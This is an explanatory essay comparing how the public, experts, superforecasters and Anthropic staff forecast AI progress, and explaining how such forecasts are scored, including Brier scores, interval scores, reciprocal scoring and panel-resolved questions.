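In the same wave, the groups rated AI's expected importance in 2040 on a scale by the writer Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Among people who had also taken part in the first wave, experts gave an average rating of 8.1, superforecasters 7.9 and the public 7.3. Superforecasters expected AI to be slightly less important than experts did, even though they expected the eight-hour tasks sooner.

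### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, compares answers from 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives some details of the design. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public between 11 and 23 August through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled staff in every department between 9 and 12 August and did not weight their answers.

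The survey listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way. Half of the public sample answered for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the staff answered for 2030.

| Survey result | US adults | Anthropic staff |
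|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that people expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only the adults who have jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

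Like the Swedish survey, the first row gives shares of people, not probabilities, and a gap in shares can make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Suppose people say that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 whenever they think the chance is above 50%, and that the probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (about two thirds of people are within 15 points of their group's average). Then the public's average probability would be about 46% and the staff's about 70%. The 52-point gap in shares would come from a 24-point gap in average probability. The survey did not ask for probabilities, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

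The public could answer "don't know", while employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If a fifth of the public chose it on the Nobel question, the 39% who said yes were only about 31% of everyone asked. Even if all the undecided people had said yes, the total would have been only about 51%, so the missing answers can't account for the gap between the groups.

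Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, the biggest change on any item.

Anthropic sells AI, wrote the questions and surveyed its own employees, who knew that their employer was asking. Sacher and colleagues describe the staff as people who build and use the most advanced AI every day, and stress that their answers are not the company's official forecast. The staff are also not typical of experts. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 most LEAP experts rejected the timelines of AI company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. A headline that contrasts "the public" with "AI experts" based on Anthropic's figures would leave out many experts whose views lie in between.

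### Where the groups agree

Sacher and colleagues found that the public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. In LEAP's results for the end of 2026, the groups were also close.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that expected unemployment rose at almost the same rate in each group as the share of their own work that people thought AI could do increased. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups do not seem to have different theories of the labour market. This is only a correlation, though, and a generally gloomy person might give high answers to both questions without connecting them.

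LEAP's experts were more hopeful than the public about some effects of AI, but not all. In the eighth wave, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. But similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. Superforecasters were less worried about relationships, with 50.9% expecting this harm.

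### Does the public expect less because it uses AI less?

Anthropic's staff have far more experience of advanced AI than most people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Non-technical employees' use of AI for coding also rose, from about twice a month each in August 2025 to 90 times a month in May 2026, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Someone who has seen their own job change that fast has a reason to expect the change to continue.

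Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They also put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median result was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and the largest part of the gap came from different beliefs about how much time AI saves. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in less than four and a half years. The respondents did not state these growth rates themselves and may not expect them.

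The public and experts mostly agreed about what AI can do now, which suggests that their predictions don't differ simply because the public is unaware of current capabilities. Experience with AI tools could still matter. A person may know from the news that AI can write software and still doubt that it will soon do much of her own job, because the tools she has tried saved her ten minutes a day.

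A bigger problem is that people choose how much to use AI. Anthropic (2026) published results from a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. About 6% of Americans used it daily both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than average about every harm the survey listed. But nearly two thirds of these heavy users described themselves as people who try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public, so they may have been optimistic about technology before they started using AI. The survey also measured worry rather than forecasts. Someone can stop worrying about her job because she has learned how much AI can do, or because she has seen how often it fails.

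### Caution about change

People who dislike the idea of a world full of AI may also doubt that it will come. In LEAP's eighth wave, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and the public gave the latest. But these are only three groups, and the influence could run the other way, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to expect benefits.

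Other evidence suggests that many people keep the two judgements separate. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. Although the overall mood was negative, positive responses outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth. On whether it would create more jobs, negative responses led by about 30 points. These are totals for the whole sample, so they don't show how many individuals held both views.

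In Anthropic's YouGov survey, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Caution can't easily explain the whole gap, because if disliking AI made people deny its abilities, far fewer should have rated it that highly. Caution may still affect forecasts for distant years, since people have no current system to check their feelings against. None of these surveys tests that.

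### Different readings of the question

Part of the gap in Anthropic's survey may come from differences in people's jobs rather than disagreement about AI. Employees and the public were both estimating how much of their own work AI could do. A care worker who answers 20% and a programmer who answers 80% could have the same view of what AI will be able to do in 2030. To find out whether they disagree, a survey would have to ask both about the same job.

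People may also interpret "Nobel-level discovery" differently. One person may imagine an AI that finds a new drug after scientists have told it what to look for, and another an AI that thinks of the question, runs the laboratory and writes the paper. If staff tend to picture the first and the public the second, staff will say yes more often even if both groups expect AI to have the same abilities.

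Questions about a benchmark score or a number of gigawatts leave less room for misunderstanding, but LEAP found gaps on those too. Misunderstanding the measure probably does not explain the gap in dates on the eight-hour question, because the groups agreed on the question about the end of 2026, which used the same measure. That agreement would be weaker evidence if the survey displayed the current value, as it did for work hours, because people could then give a sensible short-term answer by staying close to that value, without understanding the measure.

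The FrontierMath result is harder to trust because the public's median forecast was a score of exactly 50%. Many people have never seen such a test, and those with no idea what score to expect may choose the middle of the scale, as they do when asked for a probability.

Murphy and colleagues checked whether carelessness or poor understanding explained the public's lower forecasts. They split the public group by members' accuracy in other studies and found no systematic difference in how much progress the more and less accurate members expected. If the gap came mainly from people who weren't paying attention, the more accurate members should have been closer to the experts. But LEAP recruited mostly engaged participants, so it may have had few careless ones to compare.

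### Do optimists go into AI?

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to apply to an AI company, and the company has more reason to hire them. Anthropic's staff might therefore have expected rapid progress before they joined.

LEAP partially tests whether working in AI attracts optimists. If it does, LEAP's industry experts should have expected faster progress than its economists. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. So there is little sign that people in the AI industry are more optimistic than other experts. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to show much about the staff of a company like Anthropic. All the experts had also agreed to answer questions about AI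 for years, which people who think AI is unimportant might not do.

Experts may forecast more AI progress than the public because people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI work. Superforecasters are a better test of this explanation, because few of them work in AI. They usually forecast about as much progress as experts do, and much more than the public does, so something other than a career in AI must be able to make people expect faster progress. Forecasting skill does not seem to be the reason, because the more accurate members of LEAP's public group did not expect more progress than the less accurate ones. Superforecasters may follow AI news more closely, or be more willing to assume that a trend will continue, but LEAP's published comparisons do not distinguish between these explanations.

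Anthropic's staff all chose to work there and all use advanced AI all day, so the surveys cannot show whether their forecasts differ because of who joins the company or because of their experience with AI. Sacher and colleagues questioned employees only after they had joined. The company could ask new recruits for forecasts before their first day and again six months later, although their colleagues' opinions would also have influenced them by then. A better experiment would ask a group of ordinary office workers for forecasts before and after giving a random half of them the same AI agents that Anthropic's staff use. If only the workers with the agents moved towards the staff's answers, experience with AI would explain at least part of the gap.

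## How accurate are non-experts' forecasts of AI?

On most of LEAP's questions, the public expected less AI progress than the experts did. It is too early to tell which group was more accurate, because most of the dates are still years away. The AI forecasts that can be checked today come mainly from superforecasters and from volunteers who follow AI closely, with almost none from representative samples of the public. These forecasts were too low more often than too high.

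### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

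The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her answer affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Under some simpler rules, an honest answer doesn't give the best expected score. If the score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, someone who believed 80% would expect a score of 0.32 from saying 80% and 0.20 from saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

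Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can get different Brier scores. If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21 on average. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of those days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. She is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, because she can tell days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely, an ability researchers call discrimination.

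ForecastBench (2025) tests people and language models on the same questions about many subjects. On 498 questions, superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121, where lower is better. The public's median was more accurate on 22% of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that about a year later, the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd on the project's leaderboard as language models overtook it. So someone who only wants accurate answers to general questions can now do better by asking a language model than by polling the public.

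Those questions were not specifically about AI. In an older record of forecasts about AI, Metaculus volunteers' combined forecasts on yes-or-no questions scored 0.207. Critics called this close to chance. Metaculus disagreed, pointing out that its forecasts beat naive baselines and that its volunteers did better when predicting quantities. A score of 0.207 is better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%, but that is easy to beat. If 29% of the events had happened, a person who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.207 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Comparing 0.207 with ForecastBench's scores is not very informative either, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

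### Scoring an interval

A forecaster can give a 90% interval for a quantity such as a price or a test score. The interval score is the width of the interval plus, if the true value falls outside it, 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the true value is 35. The interval from 10 to 30 is 20 wide and misses by 5, so it scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The interval from 0 to 60 is three times as wide, but it contains the value and scores 60.

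With a multiplier of 20, a forecaster does best by giving her honest 90% interval. Raising the top of the interval by one unit adds one point for certain and saves 20 points if the true value lies above it. This is worth doing as long as she thinks the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20, so she should stop when 5% remains above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, which leaves 5% below the interval and 90% inside. For an 80% interval, the multiplier is 10.

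### Intervals that could not all be right

In a November 2024 questionnaire, Carlini asked readers for a 90% interval on the share of other participants that the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest by 2027. Carlini (2025) plotted the answers the following February and found that the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lay inside more than half of them.

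At least half of Carlini's readers will be wrong whatever happens, so bad luck can't fully explain their errors. It usually could when a group of forecasters misses together, because one surprising event can catch out many careful people. A reader with no idea could have answered "0% to 100%" and received an interval score of 100, where lower is better. A reader who answered "30% to 50%" will score 1,000 if AI beats 99% of participants. Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected a great deal from AI and among those who expected very little.

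Some readers put the top of their range below 50%, a level Carlini thought an existing model had probably passed before they answered. By the time of his analysis, OpenAI's o3 was already in the top 1% on Codeforces, a programming contest site, although it had not yet entered a live contest. On a question about the price of using AI, Carlini noted that a Chinese model slightly weaker than the leading ones already cost $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text). He expected most ranges that excluded $1 to be wrong.

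Carlini did not grade any forecasts in February 2025, and most of the questions are still open because they concern 2027 and 2030. But at least one common answer now looks wrong. Most readers were sceptical that AI would be the first to prove new theorems, and many seemed to think that the number by 2027 would be zero. Carlini thought they were probably right. Then OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, reported that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that further proofs have followed quickly, including some from Google. To grade forecasts of the exact number, Carlini will have to decide how to count a theorem that a mathematician and an AI model proved together.

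His respondents were also people who read an AI researcher's website and chose to spend half an hour on forecasts. Many may well have been programmers or researchers, so their overconfidence is only indirect evidence about people who never read about AI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In one survey, volunteers made forecasts for a date that has now passed. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked readers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the website's newsletter and its posts on X.

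Few of the 421 respondents resembled the general public. 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was above 10%. The survey therefore measures how accurate well-informed enthusiasts were over one year, and at most about a quarter of them were non-experts.

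The last column below shows how often people's 80% intervals contained the outcome. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid interval for each measure.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
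| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

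On the five benchmarks, the median forecasts were good. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 percentage points and the actual gain was 47. Based on some forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that the forecast was too low because people considered the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising, and because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

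The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out when the answers were combined.

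The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, in which OpenAI's part dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The same respondents expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was.

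The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no outcome. The Brier scores for the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast, and three questions are far too few to call the forecasters poor.

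The intervals were much better calibrated than those of Carlini's readers. Across all seven measures, about 77% contained the outcome, close to the 80% respondents were aiming for. One reason may be that intervals were optional, and fewer than half of the respondents gave one. People who are comfortable with uncertainty were probably more likely to do so.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups forecast benchmark results about equally well (p = 0.39). So a person's accuracy on one year of benchmark forecasts gives little reason to trust their date for human-level AI.

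The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, which isn't over yet. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting professionally and came third in the 2025 survey, has already judged some of her own forecasts for the year. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the length of software tasks that the best model would complete half the time at the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about five when she made the forecast, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts far too conservative.

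### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters have a longer record. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the risks involved. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Both had also done much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. Few other studies have scored ordinary people alongside specialists on questions like these. But that result combines all four subjects, so we can't tell from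 it how far behind the public was on AI.

In the best-known miss, both groups thought it unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

A miss like this worsens a forecaster's average score considerably when there are few questions. Someone who gives a 5% probability to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90 for that question. Over 38 questions, this adds 0.024 to their average, about the same as the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench. If the AI systems had fallen a few points short that summer, the same forecasters would have looked noticeably more accurate.

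Some forecasts have been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions, many by heads of AI companies. By September 2026 it had settled five. The prediction of the olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four had expected too much, for example that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects bold claims, which probably fail more often than ordinary ones. Still, a member of the public who repeated company leaders' predictions could have been too optimistic about 2025, while the superforecasters were too pessimistic.

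### First signs from LEAP

LEAP could eventually provide the missing record, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to track its panelists' accuracy. The institute's report on the eighth wave doesn't score the forecasts, but events have nearly settled two of the questions the public answered.

One of them is the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take, then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows an 80% chance of success.

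All three groups expected growth to slow. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform* (tdko, 2025), a post on an AI discussion forum. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, 3.6 times as long. About as much time remained in the year as had passed since GPT-5, so growth at the same rate would have brought the record to 5.4 hours by the end of the year.

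The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question asks for the longest horizon that any model reaches during the year, so the public's median was already too low, and the other two medians were almost certain to prove too low as well.

On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR has found similar trends for 50% and 80% success. If the 80% horizon has doubled at that pace since May, it will be about 14 hours at the end of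 the year, four times the highest of LEAP's three medians. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) shows a higher estimate, 26.7 hours on 1 September, which someone calculated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. METR measured neither figure, so the size of the forecasting error is still uncertain.

The measure has weaknesses. METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the human times for its newer tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the doubling time. Dividing 14 hours by 2.3 still gives about 6 hours, well above what any of the groups expected. The LEAP panelists were predicting METR's published number,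 so an error in the human times would affect their scores only if METR corrected it.

Models improved fast enough to keep AI time horizons doubling, but a forecaster might reasonably have expected the doublings to take longer once models were past half an hour. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

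A person may also have given a low number because she had watched AI fail at her own work. Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models given the messier tasks the companies' staff assign reach 80% success only on work that takes a person minutes. METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result a computer can check. The question asked about METR's benchmark, so a respondent could lose points even if she was right about AI in her office.

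The other nearly settled question is about FrontierMath, where LEAP's median forecasts for 2030 were 75% for experts and 50% for the public. The AI Digest's readers had expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right. That score was only nine points below the public's forecast for five years later. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Both of LEAP's median forecasts will almost certainly prove too low, the public's by about twice as much as the experts'.

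### Why a short record says so little

None of these results comes from a random sample of the public giving probabilities about AI. LEAP's public group is unusually engaged, and Zhang and Dafoe's question has no rule for deciding the outcome. Anthropic's survey will eventually show what share of people were right, but its respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There seems to be no published set of resolved AI forecasts large enough to show whether events that typical adults give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

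Asking more questions about AI helps measure forecasters' accuracy less than one might expect, because the outcomes tend to move together. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. Anyone who didn't foresee that model would probably have guessed too low on both. In an extreme case, a forecaster might give a 70% probability to each of ten developments that depend entirely on whether the next generation of models works well. Even if 70% is exactly right, either all ten will happen or none will, so her forecasts will look either far too cautious or far too confident.

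If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions tell us only as much about a forecaster's average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated questions would. With an illustrative r of 0.3, forty questions are equivalent to about three unrelated ones, and a thousand to about 3.3. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because they are all forecasting the same events. The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, all faced the same ten outcomes in the same year.

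The public's median implied less progress than the experts' on 71% of LEAP's comparable forecasts, so which group proves more accurate depends largely on how fast AI advances. If progress keeps exceeding the experts' forecasts, as on FrontierMath, the public's median will be further off on most of those questions. If progress stalls, it will be closer on most of them. Either result could look like dozens of independent successes for one group. To learn whether the public judges AI well, LEAP would need outcomes from several different years that don't all depend on the speed of progress, such as court rulings, electricity prices near data centres or the number of schools that ban chatbots.

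## How can forecasts be judged when the outcome is decades away?

Brier scores and interval scores can't be calculated until the outcome is known. A forecaster who is 40 today will be 114 when a question about 2100 resolves, and at 5% interest a $100 prize paid then is worth less than $3 now. She has little reason to work hard on her answer, and people who want to use her forecast before then can't check whether she is good at such questions.

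Extinction forecasts are even harder to judge, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of human extinction by 2100 is q, states p, and will get a Brier score afterwards. She can receive the score only if humanity survives, and then her penalty is p². Although the Brier score normally rewards honesty, her expected penalty here is (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p is 0%, whatever she believes.

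*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes existential risk as an area where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. It proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgments. Other researchers have tried short-run questions anyway, asked a panel to decide the outcome, or paid people for answers that turn out to be more common than expected.

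### Short-run questions as stand-ins

The simplest method is to ask people to forecast events in the next few years that should turn out differently depending on who is right about 2100. Researchers score these forecasts when the dates pass, then give more weight to the long-run forecasts of people who did well.

Short-term forecasts can help judge long-term ones only if people who disagree about 2100 also disagree about the next few years, and often they don't. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger described a project in which 22 people spent 50 to 100 hours each on the risk from AI. One group put the risk at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. The researchers asked participants to forecast many events before 2030 and to say how each outcome would change their minds about the risk. Based on their answers, resolving the best of these questions could be expected to narrow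 the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause some very bad outcome within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. Events before 2030 provide little evidence about whether it would come in 2060 or 2400.

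Forecasting the near future may also take a different skill from forecasting decades ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no clear link between how well people forecast a year of benchmark scores and when they expected machines to overtake human workers.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that cannot talk to each other, and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are to that median. The organiser can pay them as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

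If M is the other group's median and f is a forecaster's answer, her penalty is (f − M)², which she expects to be smallest when f is her best estimate of M. So the score is proper, but for a question about what other forecasters will say. For it to reward her best guess about the world, she has to expect the others to seek the truth too, with roughly the same information she has, so that her best guess about their answer is the same as her best guess about the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without talking because each expects the others to pick it.

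Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer other than their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They get a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these, none of them gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The method therefore needs some forecasters whom the others trust to work hard.

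It also gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them. A woman who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and expects the other group's median to be 1%, does best by writing 1%, even if she has read something important that the others have not. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery moves the median only if she persuades many of her teammates, so teammates also have to share what they find.

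In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited volunteers on Prolific to test whether ordinary people could use the method. The 1,284 people in the final sample forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers told one random third that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. They told another third that the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would win. In the last third, a lottery would pick the five winners.

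| Group | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Winners chosen by lottery | −0.34 |
| Scored against the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

The two groups of volunteers with a reason to be accurate did equally well, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, based on people's whole range of forecasts instead of their middle value, scoring against the outcomes worked slightly better. The instructions don't seem to have been very hard to follow. Of the 1,479 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 67 for failing checks of comprehension or attention and 72 for giving impossible forecasts, such as a 25% value above their 50% value.

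This was an easy case for reciprocal scoring, though. Volunteers had little reason to think that superforecasters would disagree with them much about the oil price, so predicting the panel's forecast was nearly the same task as predicting the price. Many people would expect superforecasters to disagree with them about extinction from AI, and the experiment can't show what they would write in that case.

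A second study used the method for estimates that could not be checked against any outcome. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The policies included a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

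Both teams were also wrong in the forecasts that could be checked, which were their initial estimates of total deaths without any new policy. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. Both teams had read the same news and the same epidemiological models, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

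### Leaving the decision to a panel

Some questions are hard to resolve because the event is vaguely defined. People in 2030 may still argue about whether AI progress has been "rapid", even with all the evidence. An organiser can settle such questions by naming a panel in advance and letting it vote.

LEAP uses a panel to decide the outcome of several questions. In its eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Using a panel avoids arguments about definitions, but it doesn't shorten the wait. A forecaster who says this will happen in 2035 may be scored soon, while one who says it never will has to wait until 2100.

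The panel also has to exist when the question is resolved, and its members have to judge well. For its question about AI progress by 2030, the institute plans to survey the LEAP panel in December of that year. If the panel is gone or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit another with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. A panel with a different mix might vote differently on the same facts, so forecasters have to allow for that too.

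### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

That question about 2030 led to the most instructive argument so far about this kind of resolution. It asked what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match, and it came with about three pages describing the scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel, and no human freelance software engineer can outperform it. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

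When Murphy and colleagues first released their report in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported this figure as the probability experts gave to the tech leaders' timeline.

Critics on an online forum raised two objections, one of which was that the report had left out the words "best match". Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take about eight hours. Someone who expected much less progress still had to treat "slow" as the closest description, so a forecast for "slow" did not mean they expected those robots to exist. The institute's researchers quickly accepted this objection.

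The more serious objection was that the experts had not given probabilities. One respondent might be certain that exactly 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. If the score is the squared error, both should answer 30%, so their answers don't show how different their expectations are.

The score can't distinguish the two respondents later either. If the whole panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, both get the same penalty of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, although one thought this quite possible and the other had ruled it out. If exactly 30% choose it, both get a perfect score, including the respondent who thought that result impossible. A question about the chance that more than half the panel will choose "rapid" would have distinguished them immediately, because one would have answered 0% and the other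 30%.

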